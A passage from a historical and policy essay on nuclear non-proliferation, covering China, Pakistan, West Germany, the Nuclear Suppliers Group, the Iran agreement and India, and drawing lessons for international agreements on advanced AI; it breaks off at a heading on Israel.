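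He was right about the risk of failure, partly for a reason he didn't know. The material for the first Chinese bomb came from a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson himself thought China might never finish. American analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium and believed that a site at Baotou held the reactor, but Baotou processed uranium. As late as August 1964, the official estimate put the first test after the end of that year.

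On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed. They still wanted to approach Moscow once more. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

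The contingency plans that Burr and Richelson found show that the planning was real, although Bundy later called the episode just talk. No president came close to ordering an attack. The Soviet refusal shows that superpower collusion had limits. Within four years the two governments had written a treaty to restrain other countries, including their own allies, but they never agreed on what to do about a hostile state that neither controlled.

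### China's case against the treaty

On 13 June 1968, the day after the General Assembly commended the treaty, the *People's Daily* denounced it as a fraud. The commentary, as translated in Peking Review (1968), called it a "thoroughly unequal treaty". The commentator objected that the United States and the Soviet Union could go on building and stockpiling nuclear weapons without promising not to use them on countries that had none, while those countries lost the right to arm in self-defence and accepted restrictions even on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. He or she also mocked the rule that forty ratifications were enough to bring the treaty into force, taking it as proof that the sponsors couldn't find wider support.

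India, Brazil and other non-aligned states had argued much of this in Geneva, without the invective. China's distinctive complaint was that the treaty was part of a plot against it, in which American and Soviet promises of protection drew India and other neighbours into an encirclement. This was exaggerated but had some basis. In 1962 Rusk had seen China as a target of a non-proliferation agreement, and in January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb.

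Beijing also could not influence the treaty's text, since it was absent from the Geneva negotiations and did not take over China's UN seat from Taipei until 1971. But exclusion can't fully explain why China stayed out of the treaty, because it did not join until 21 years after it took the seat.

China's position on proliferation was ambivalent. According to the National Security Archive (2004), which collects declassified American documents, China called for the complete abolition of nuclear weapons while defending every country's right to develop them. Its official policy was not to help other countries do so.

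### France, the easier outsider

France had similar objections to rules made by the superpowers. Charles de Gaulle believed a great power needed nuclear weapons, and his government refused to sign the treaty. But in June 1968 it told the General Assembly that it would behave exactly like the states that joined.

American intelligence more or less believed this. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) includes a December 1968 estimate in which analysts did not expect France, which had supplied Israel with a reactor in the 1950s, to do anything more to spread nuclear weapons. The same estimate describes a struggling French force whose bombers could reach Soviet targets only on one-way missions. Washington had considered bombing China, but within a few years of the estimate the Nixon administration was secretly helping France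 with its missiles.

The French pledge was limited by the treaty's own rules, which let a member sell a plant for separating plutonium if the buyer accepted safeguards. In the 1970s France contracted to build one for Pakistan at Chashma. By 1977 France wanted to get out of the deal, and in 1978 it slowed the work drastically. It joined the treaty in August 1992. Its absence did limited damage because it wanted roughly what its allies wanted on most proliferation questions, and they could put pressure on it when it didn't.

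### What China gave Pakistan

China and Pakistan shared an adversary in India and had been close since the early 1960s. China became Pakistan's main arms supplier after the United States cut off weapons sales to both sides during the 1965 India-Pakistan war. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan set out to match it.

The best evidence that China helped Pakistan comes from American intelligence, although censors have removed much of it. According to a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate of January 1983, published by Burr, China gave verbal consent in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability, and in 1976 made a hedged and conditional commitment to provide weapons technology. The estimate raises the possibility that China had by then supplied a fairly complete package of information on a proven weapon design. A State Department report, also from 1983 and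 quoted in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), is firmer that China helped with producing fissile material, but it too describes help with weapon design only as "possibly" given.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, left a much more specific account. In a passage that the Deccan Herald reproduces, he wrote that China had supplied drawings of a weapon and 50 kilograms of enriched uranium. The Daily Beast's *Pakistan's Dirty Nuclear Secret*, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, dates the transfer to 1982 and says the uranium was enough for two bombs. Khan is not an ideal witness, because his own smuggling network had been exposed and he had an interest in showing that governments stood behind this kind of trade. But his account is consistent with the American records and with the Chinese-language material that inspectors in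 Libya found among weapon-design documents supplied by Pakistan. Pakistan probably also helped China by sharing its centrifuge technology.

Chinese officials denied helping other countries develop nuclear weapons, usually in carefully worded statements. In 1982 they would not give American diplomats an unequivocal answer. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. An American official noted in the margin of a cable that the statement did not cover the future. Chinese diplomats said privately that it did, but the Reagan administration never got that in writing.

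It is harder to say how much of this the treaty would have prevented. China would clearly have breached Article I if it had been a member. But it was motivated by rivalry with India, which membership would not have ended, and some of the trade continued after it joined. In 1995, for example, a Chinese firm sold Pakistan ring magnets for enrichment centrifuges, possibly without the central government's knowledge.

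The United States did not press as hard as it could have, either, because it wanted the help of both Pakistan and China against the Soviet Union. The Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan in the spring of 1979 over its nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter set the sanctions aside provided that Pakistan did not test a weapon, and Reagan sent support to the Afghan rebels through Pakistan.

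### How China came in

China's development plans depended on electricity from nuclear power, and American companies such as Westinghouse hoped for reactor contracts worth billions of dollars. In December 1982 the US embassy in Beijing recommended using this shared interest to gain some influence over Chinese exports, which by then were thought to include unsafeguarded uranium and heavy water for Argentina and South Africa. Talks on nuclear cooperation began in July 1983. China joined the IAEA in January 1984, the month of Zhao's toast, and signed an agreement with the United States in 1985.

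Congress then withheld the reward, barring American firms from selling China reactors until a president certified that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. No president did so until 1997. In the meantime, Chinese policy changed gradually. China still publicly criticised the treaty as discriminatory in 1986, and a Foreign Ministry official said in 1989 that it remained opposed. China acceded in March 1992.

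Even then, China read its obligations narrowly. In January 1992 American diplomats objected to its sale of a power reactor to Pakistan. They wanted China to insist on full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, not just the imported one. The Foreign Ministry's expert replied, correctly, that the treaty did not require this. The Nuclear Suppliers Group required it, but China was not a member. In May 1996, after the dispute over the ring magnets, China publicly promised not to assist any unsafeguarded facility. It joined the suppliers' group in 2004.

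Access to technology explains the sequence better than pressure does. The treaty's terms also helped, because the 1967 cut-off date allowed China to join as a nuclear-weapon state 24 years late and keep its arsenal without anyone's permission. China gained a privileged place in a system it had called unequal, and the existing members did not have to reopen the treaty to get its signature.

### Three-way arms control and the end of New START

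China has consistently refused limits on its own weapons, and joining the non-proliferation treaty did not commit it to any. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions" and that other nuclear-weapon states should join the talks "when conditions are ripe". It doesn't specify what ratio between arsenals would meet those conditions.

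The argument from numbers is fair. Until it expired in February 2026, New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, two and a half times China's entire stockpile. If all three countries froze their forces at present levels, China would be accepting permanent inferiority. An equal ceiling would mean either very deep American and Russian cuts or letting China build more warheads.

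In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University in Beijing also gives a historical reason. He argues that China learned about arms control as its target, because the superpowers tested as much as they needed and then proposed bans on testing. China behaves like the weaker side, putting a force that can survive an attack ahead of reassuring its rivals and keeping that force secret. It resists even exchanges of information, which would limit no weapons, because a small arsenal is safer when the other side doesn't know where all of it is.

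China is getting stronger, however. Wu cites estimates that its stockpile grew from around 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and satellite images show it building 320 silos for intercontinental missiles. Whatever the motive for this buildup, it is hard to reconcile with the white paper's assurance that China never engages in an arms race.

The growth of China's arsenal has changed American planning. Officials used to treat China as a "lesser-included" threat, meaning that a force large enough to deter Russia would also deter China. Many now doubt this, and a treaty that limits the United States to parity with Russia looks less attractive to those who want to deter both at once. Wu expects that if Washington deploys more warheads, Moscow will do the same. Beijing would then face two even larger arsenals and have a better excuse for staying out of arms control.

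In 2020, the first Trump administration tried and failed to shame China into joining arms control talks. After New START expired, the second Trump administration promised a new era of multilateral arms control, but Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, finds that by September it had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia. Meanwhile, France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal, and China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, as Perry World House reports.

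Wu thinks China should learn to value risk reduction as its forces grow, and the United States should accept that each country can destroy the other. He admits that the United States is instead planning more warheads and a large missile defence.

### Does the nuclear record predict China's conduct on AI?

In 1964 China was a poor country that had tested one nuclear bomb. Perry World House now calls it a global leader in AI alongside the United States. China's nuclear record is useful for thinking about AI governance only where the reasons for its behaviour still apply.

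Being behind evidently isn't enough to make China refuse an arms control agreement. China was among the first to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, though a ban would hold its warhead design at a lower level than that of the United States. By Wu's count, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. (Neither country has ratified the treaty.) By then China had a working deterrent and had taken part in the negotiations. Its refusals of the 1963 test ban and of talks in 2020 do fit the idea that it rejects agreements that preserve another country's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits less well, since it put no ceiling on China's arsenal.

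China's rhetoric is also a poor guide to what it will do. It called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory for two decades and then joined it. In its 2025 white paper, China still complains about countries that restrict others' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation", though it now belongs to the suppliers' group that controls nuclear exports. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that the white paper also calls for an international framework for military AI and repeats China's position that such systems must stay under human control at all times.

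The Pakistan case supports the narrower prediction that a capable state outside an agreement may pass the technology to a partner for strategic reasons, and that other governments may tolerate this when they need that state for something else. France's reactor for Israel shows that this is not unique to China.

The biggest difference is how much China's absence would matter. The nuclear treaty could do without China for its first 24 years because most of the countries that might have built a bomb depended on Washington or Moscow. An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would need China, the second-largest power, from the start, since the United States would have little reason to hold back while its closest competitor carried on. China's position in AI is therefore closer to the Soviet Union's in the nuclear talks than to its own at that time. The Soviet Union rejected a plan in 1946 that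 would have left the Americans ahead, and negotiated twenty years later, when it had a large arsenal. A cap that held each country to its present computing power would also leave the United States ahead. An equal cap would avoid this problem, but only if the United States agreed to give up its lead.

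## Western Europe: restrained states, suppliers and negotiators with Iran

China was able to stay outside the NPT until 1992. West Germany could not stay out as easily, because the Soviet Union wanted the treaty largely to prevent it from getting nuclear weapons. West European firms were selling reactors and plutonium plants to countries that might misuse them, and three European governments later opened the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

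### West Germany and the shared NATO force

The United States sent its first nuclear weapons to Western Europe in 1954, when NATO doubted that it could stop a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. By 1960 the United States had thousands there. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, describes the system that NATO leaders approved in December 1957. American troops kept custody of the warheads on allied territory, while allied forces had some of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Nobody could arm those aircraft and missiles until the American president released the warheads.

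West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the promise did not rule out getting them from someone else. Remarks by West German politicians in the early 1960s worried governments on both sides of the Cold War. The United States responded with the Multilateral Force, the planned fleet with mixed crews. Officials in Washington hoped it would give West Germany enough say in nuclear decisions that it would not want a bomb of its own. Soviet officials expected the opposite. In April 1963 Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, predicted that the West Germans would first replace the fleet's rule of unanimity with majority voting, which would end the American veto.

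The Soviet Union objected to German access much more than to NATO's existing arrangements. In October 1963 Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose those arrangements if a treaty restrained West Germany. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, was furious and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces explicitly. A few weeks later Gromyko told Kennedy that Moscow would sign a treaty if the United States dropped the fleet.

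The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, unintentionally strengthened the case against the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. In the autumn of 1964 he said, first privately and then in public, that if NATO could not agree on the fleet, West Germany and the United States would share nuclear weapons on their own. President Johnson warned him not to try. Britain then proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force that would combine its own bombers and submarines with American submarines. Johnson concluded that no version would be acceptable to both West Germany and Britain. The Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss joked that the British proposal had sunk the original fleet before either existed. But important American and West German officials continued to support the original plan well into 1966, according to *Killing the MLF?*, a study of Harold Wilson's government.

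West Germany ended up with a part in nuclear planning instead of a share in the weapons. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, proposed a committee on nuclear consultation in 1965, and by December 1966 NATO had turned it into a permanent Nuclear Planning Group with a seat for West Germany. American officials called consultation, planning and training "software" and a shared force "hardware". Erhard had told Johnson in September 1966 that nobody expected hardware any longer, so long as the German people knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy.

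The superpowers could now trade concessions. The Soviet draft treaty of 1965 would have barred non-nuclear states from any part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. During a week of talks in New York in September 1966, Soviet negotiators dropped that wording, as well as language against training allied troops and stationing weapons in allied countries. In return they got a ban on transferring weapons to either individual states or groups of states, which ruled out the fleet. The treaty covers warheads but not the means of delivering them, so West Germany could still own aircraft designed to carry American bombs.

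Some supporters of European integration expected a future European federation to take over French and British nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured Johnson that the treaty would allow such a federation to inherit the nuclear status of one of its members, and the United States told its allies the same.

Alberque, who was working at NATO when he wrote his history, treats Moscow's silence about the American interpretations as acceptance. That is probably right for the 1960s, since Soviet delegates stopped raising the subject in Geneva. But in 2015 Russia told the treaty's review conference that NATO violates Articles I and II by training crews from non-nuclear countries to use nuclear weapons.

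*Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation* (2020), a history from the German studies institute AICGS in Washington, calls West Germany's part in nuclear sharing the precondition for the NPT. American officials thought much the same at the time. The question of who protects Europe's non-nuclear states has since come up again. Perry World House reports that in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced "forward deterrence", a policy under which a larger French arsenal would help protect other European countries.

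### The Euratom compromise

West Germany also cared who would inspect its nuclear industry. Together with France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, it belonged to Euratom, which had its own inspectors. The NPT would bring IAEA inspectors into five of these countries but not into France, which had nuclear weapons. The five feared that this would divide their common nuclear market, duplicate the inspections they already had and expose commercial secrets to foreign competitors. The Soviet Union still rejected Euratom's inspections as a substitute for the IAEA's.

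NATO governments argued about this from April 1967, with the United States carrying proposals between them and Moscow. The draft of January 1968 settled the principle that every non-nuclear member of the treaty must accept IAEA safeguards, but it let them negotiate the terms "individually or together with other States". Euratom could therefore bargain for its members as a group.

West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Joining helped Brandt improve relations with Eastern Europe. But the five Euratom countries delayed ratifying it until they knew what the inspections would involve, and Euratom and the IAEA did not sign an agreement until April 1973. Under the agreement, nuclear plant operators report their material to Euratom, which keeps the accounts and passes them to the IAEA. Euratom's inspectors do much of the routine checking. The IAEA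 observes some of their inspections and takes its own measurements so that it doesn't have to rely on Euratom alone.

The five countries ratified together in May 1975, more than five years after the treaty took effect. They had not written Articles I and II, but they had real influence over how Article III would apply to them, because Moscow would have valued the treaty much less without West Germany. The non-aligned countries had no comparable leverage. In Verdier's terms, the Euratom countries were a harder case that needed a private deal.

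### Selling reactors and plutonium plants

The treaty left the main exporters free to compete. India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, showed the danger of this. The United States had supplied heavy water for India's programme, and its secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy".

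By then French and West German firms were offering equipment much more useful to a weapons programme. France agreed to build reprocessing plants for South Korea and Pakistan. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, together with plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel. Brazil had refused to join the NPT, and the package would give it both technologies that can produce material for a bomb. These deals were legal, since the NPT allowed such sales under safeguards.

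*Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar, 2018) finds that American efforts to stop these exports between 1974 and 1978 had only partial success against allies with their own commercial and strategic interests. France's two contracts eventually fell through. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil, although Brazil finished only one of the eight reactors in the next 25 years. France announced in 1976 that it would sign no new contracts for reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in 1977.

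### How the suppliers' club worked

The United States wanted nuclear suppliers to adopt a common policy. Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states, and he chose the smaller meeting. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that he did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", when proliferation threatened other countries first.

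France was the hardest country to recruit to the suppliers' group and mattered most, since Japan and West Germany were unlikely to accept limits that France refused. French diplomats worried that the group would look like a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and that the other members would isolate France and treat it as a "renegade". Kissinger promised that the group would decide only by consensus. France also had an interest in agreeing, because more nuclear states would reduce the value of its own status. France joined Canada, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union in meetings in London from 1975. The group became known as the London Club and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

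Its main tool was a trigger list, which it took over from a committee of exporters led by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. The list names goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors, heavy water and equipment for reprocessing fuel. A company can export these goods if its own government grants a licence, and applying for one triggers conditions on the sale. The buyer's government must promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards, and pass the item on only under the same conditions. If it refuses, the exporting government denies the licence.

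The London guidelines went further than the Zangger Committee's rules. They covered technology (designs and know-how) as well as goods, and they called for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to buyers who accepted inspection. Members would also consult each other about sales that might increase the risk of conflict.

Each supplier government could already refuse an export licence, so the suppliers needed no treaty, but competition made them reluctant to refuse. If West Germany insisted on strict terms and France did not, the buyer could get its plant from France, and West Germany would lose the contract. Even before India's test, American officials had warned that members of Zangger's committee might ignore its list if they expected France to undercut them. A private understanding solved this problem as long as it included every serious seller. In 1975 there were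 few enough sellers to negotiate as a single small group, and the buyers had no vote.

Voluntary rules also had weaknesses. They lacked the force of international law, and because France could block a decision, the group settled for what France would accept. Canada wanted to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. France opposed this, and Washington stayed out of the argument to avoid isolating France. The members had been unable to prevent the Brazilian and Pakistani contracts and left them to talks between the governments concerned. George Vest, a senior State Department official, thought the guidelines had closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself. The guidelines also could not stop theft, as Pakistan showed by building centrifuges from stolen European designs.

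Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group grew quickly. A British embassy document of 1976, *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), lists East Germany, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands among those attending. The Netherlands supplied enrichment technology then, as it supplies chipmaking machines now. The document also summarises a Soviet news agency report that raised concerns about the West German deal with Brazil and a French deal with South Africa, which put the Soviet Union closer to the United States on exports than these two American allies were.

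The IAEA published the guidelines in 1978. That year the group stopped meeting because its members could not agree on the next steps. It resumed only after the Gulf War of 1990–91, when Western governments discovered how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced. The members then adopted full-scope safeguards and a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The group now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* lists China and Brazil among them. Brazil, the buyer in the most controversial sale of 1975, now helps to set the conditions for other buyers.

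Buyers excluded from the club resented it from the start. The Shah of Iran, who was negotiating to buy French and West German nuclear power plants, was annoyed that the club had not invited Iran to its meetings in London.

### Iran and the 2015 agreement

Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002. The United States had no diplomatic relations with Tehran and invaded Iraq in 2003. Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, took the initiative. Their foreign ministers flew to Tehran in October 2003 and persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. Iran wanted relief from American sanctions and protection against an American attack, which the Europeans could not offer. The suspension ended within three years.

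In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and the United States, Russia and China joined the negotiations. The Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, including four rounds of sanctions. An interim agreement followed in 2013 and the full one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. The parties were Iran, the E3, the United States, Russia and China, with the European Union as coordinator. Iran accepted these main limits:

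- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years. That is enough for a power reactor but far too little for a weapon.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, for 15 years. That amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium.
- It would run no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for enrichment, for ten years. It had installed about 19,000.
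- It would stop enriching uranium at its underground plant at Fordow for 15 years.
- It would rebuild its reactor at Arak so that the reactor could not produce plutonium suitable for weapons.

American officials estimated that Iran needed two or three months to make enough material for one bomb, and that these limits would extend that time to about a year. In exchange, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions.

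President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran within its main limits. He then restored American sanctions, including secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with Iran. European firms had to choose between the Iranian market and the American one, and most left Iran. The E3 set up a company in 2019 to handle trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it.

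Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025), the three foreign ministers put its stock of enriched uranium at 48 times the permitted amount. They blame Iran for the agreement's collapse and mention the American departure only in passing. Their position is defensible for the later years, since in 2022 Iran rejected two offers to restore the agreement, but Iran exceeded the limits only after the United States had left.

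The most dangerous part of the stock was uranium enriched to 60 percent. *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the IAEA's last estimate as 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA cannot rule out a bomb being made from 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

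### Europe brings back the UN sanctions

The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 agreement contained a procedure called snapback. If any participant notified the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto can normally block sanctions, but here any permanent member could veto that vote and bring the sanctions back. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, even though it meant they could not later use their vetoes to protect Iran.

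The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but nearly all of the Council answered that Washington had given up that right by leaving the agreement. The E3 had stayed in the agreement. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in a 12-day war, the E3 offered to postpone the deadline for using snapback. In return, Iran would have to resume talks with Washington, return to its safeguards obligations and deal with the highly enriched uranium. The E3 judged that Iran had not taken the offer seriously and started the snapback procedure on 28 August.

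Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. A second attempt to extend the relief also failed by four votes to nine, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The restored measures include an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment and reprocessing, and asset freezes, Nichols (2025) reported for Reuters in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*.

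States disagree over whether these sanctions are in force. Iran argues that the E3 had in effect withdrawn from the agreement through their policies, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. Russia told the Council in 2026 that its mandate to discuss the matter had lapsed the previous October, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Europe could formally restore the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, but it could not make either country enforce them.

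### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were in talks. Pakistan helped to arrange a ceasefire in April and mediated the negotiations that followed. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, sets out the memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. In it, Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. They left the future of enrichment to a final agreement, which they were to negotiate within 60 days.

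The Europeans, Russia and China were not parties to this memorandum. Britain, France, Germany and Italy said only that they were ready to lift sanctions in response to Iranian steps on the nuclear programme, according to Xinhua's *Britain, France, Germany and Italy ready to lift Iran sanctions* (2026). The Europeans still had some influence. Washington had promised to end all sanctions on Iran, including the UN's, but lifting the restored UN sanctions takes a new Security Council resolution, which Britain or France can veto.

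Fighting resumed within weeks, and the 60 days ended in August without a nuclear agreement. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The United States and the E3 proposed the board's resolution, and China, Russia and Niger voted against it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* page, the Council is unlikely to act because of Chinese and Russian opposition.

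By November, inspectors had been unable to account for Iran's uranium stockpile for about 18 months. Iran says inspection reports could help the United States choose targets, and two rounds of bombing make that fear hard to dismiss. According to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stockpile and never enrich again, while Iran refuses to send the material abroad.

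### What each government could deliver

American sanctions relief mattered most to Iran because US penalties could keep banks and companies worldwide from doing business there. But no president could guarantee that the relief would last. The 2015 agreement was not a Senate-approved treaty, and Trump could leave it on his own. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, now asks what use an agreement is if the other side breaks it two months later.

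The E3 could talk to Iran when the United States would not, and by staying in the agreement they kept the power to restore UN sanctions, known as snapback. They could not give Iran the trade it expected, because their companies feared American penalties. They also could not prevent the war. Snapback was their strongest threat, and once they had carried it out they had much less to bargain with.

In December 2015 Russia shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of Iran, which brought the stockpile under the deal's limit. A deal among only the United States, China and Europe would have needed another destination for the uranium. China helped plan the new Arak reactor. It was also the main buyer of Iranian oil, so sanctions could do much less damage to Iran without China's cooperation.

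Two countries that had no seat at the 2015 talks also affected the outcome. Israel opposed the agreement, took part in both wars and said the 2026 memorandum did not bind it. Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, became a mediator.

All the parties kept to the 2015 agreement's main terms for a little over two years. The United States, the most powerful party, was the first to leave, and the others could neither bring it back nor make up for what Iran had lost. An AI agreement among the United States, China and Europe would carry the same risk, because a small group cannot easily replace its strongest member.

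## India, Israel, Pakistan and the non-nuclear majority: what happened to the states left out

Israel and Pakistan affected the Iran agreement without being parties to it, and neither had joined the NPT. They are among the countries people usually mean by states the treaty left out, but that phrase covers very different cases. India, Israel and Pakistan refused the treaty and built weapons, while North Korea joined it, left and also built weapons. South Africa gave up an arsenal, and Argentina and Brazil gave up programmes that might have led to one. Most of the rest had no realistic prospect of a bomb, and the superpowers needed little from them except votes and signatures.

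### Why India refused

India sat on the Geneva committee, known as the ENDC, from its first meeting in 1962. It could speak there but had little power to change the treaty's terms. Its negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, thought a serious treaty would stop all countries, whether or not they had nuclear weapons, from producing fissile material for weapons. According to the committee's 1967 records, he insisted that this had "nothing to do with compensation". His position fits poorly with Verdier's model, in which the nuclear powers compensate other states for restraint and every state would accept if offered enough.

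By April 1968 India had made four public objections to the treaty, which Husain (1968), who represented India in the talks, listed in a top-secret note, *NPT and Security Assurances*. India argued that the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, which Indian diplomats called vertical proliferation, that it had no firm link to disarmament, that it would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and that it imposed inspections only on countries without the bomb.

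In private Husain was less convinced. He called India's position on vertical proliferation "purely tactical", since most governments thought that subject belonged in a different treaty. He also thought India's distinction between peaceful and military nuclear explosions was scientifically untenable. He advised the government not to make too much of the Chinese threat, because the nuclear powers might respond with better security guarantees, which would remove India's reason for refusing, and because public fear of China might strengthen the Indians who wanted a bomb.

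Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, turned this advice into *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968). He told the delegation to vote for any amendment that strengthened disarmament, then explain that it did not go far enough. He added that it was "safe to predict" that no amendment would. He also told the delegation not to mention Pakistan.

Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, concludes from these papers that India had decided early to refuse to sign and used idealism to cover its national interest. The papers support his account of India's tactics but are less clear about its motives. Husain allowed that India might have to sign one day and wanted the peaceful-use clauses improved in case it did. Haksar wrote that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anybody, but that having them was neither necessary nor desirable. India had also sent an envoy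 to the major capitals in 1967 to seek a security guarantee, but he did not get one that satisfied India.

Haksar's strongest point was about China, a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour that the treaty did not bind. The 1967 cut-off date made this worse for India, because China could join as a nuclear-weapon state at any time and India never could.

India tested a device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosive, relying on the distinction that Husain had thought untenable. It dropped that description when it tested again in May 1998. Jaswant Singh (1998), then an adviser to the prime minister, defended the new tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that India was caught between Pakistan and a rising China while the nuclear powers showed no sign of disarming, and he asked why deterrence wouldn't work in India if it worked in the West. Pakistan responded with its own tests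 later that month. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries and lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

### The 2008 exemption

India lost access to foreign reactors and fuel by staying outside the treaty. From 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required full-scope safeguards from every buyer except the recognised nuclear-weapon states, and India could not accept them without exposing its weapons programme.

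In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way around the rule. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, and the United States would ask the other suppliers for an exemption. The suppliers met in Vienna in September 2008 and adopted one by consensus on the third day, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The statement cites India's promises to follow the group's export guidelines, continue its moratorium on testing and work towards a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons. In return, members could sell trigger-list goods to India's safeguarded civilian programme.

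In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow civil nuclear trade with India. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008). The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a campaign group, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected.

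WILPF also thought the exemption violated the NPT, but this is doubtful because Article III does not require full-scope safeguards, as China pointed out in 1992 when defending a reactor sale to Pakistan. The better objection is that the exemption is unfair. Japan and Germany accept inspections of all their nuclear material in return for access to nuclear trade. India now has much the same access while keeping its weapons, and imported fuel lets it save its own scarce uranium for military use.

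The exemption also reversed the usual non-proliferation bargain. In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers exclude and punish a state that demands too much. They did this to India for about three decades. Then the United States decided it wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and persuaded the others to reward India without asking it to disarm. China could have blocked the exemption but didn't. It has been less accommodating about India's 2016 application to join the suppliers' group, objecting that India has not signed the NPT.

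### Israel's undeclared arsenal

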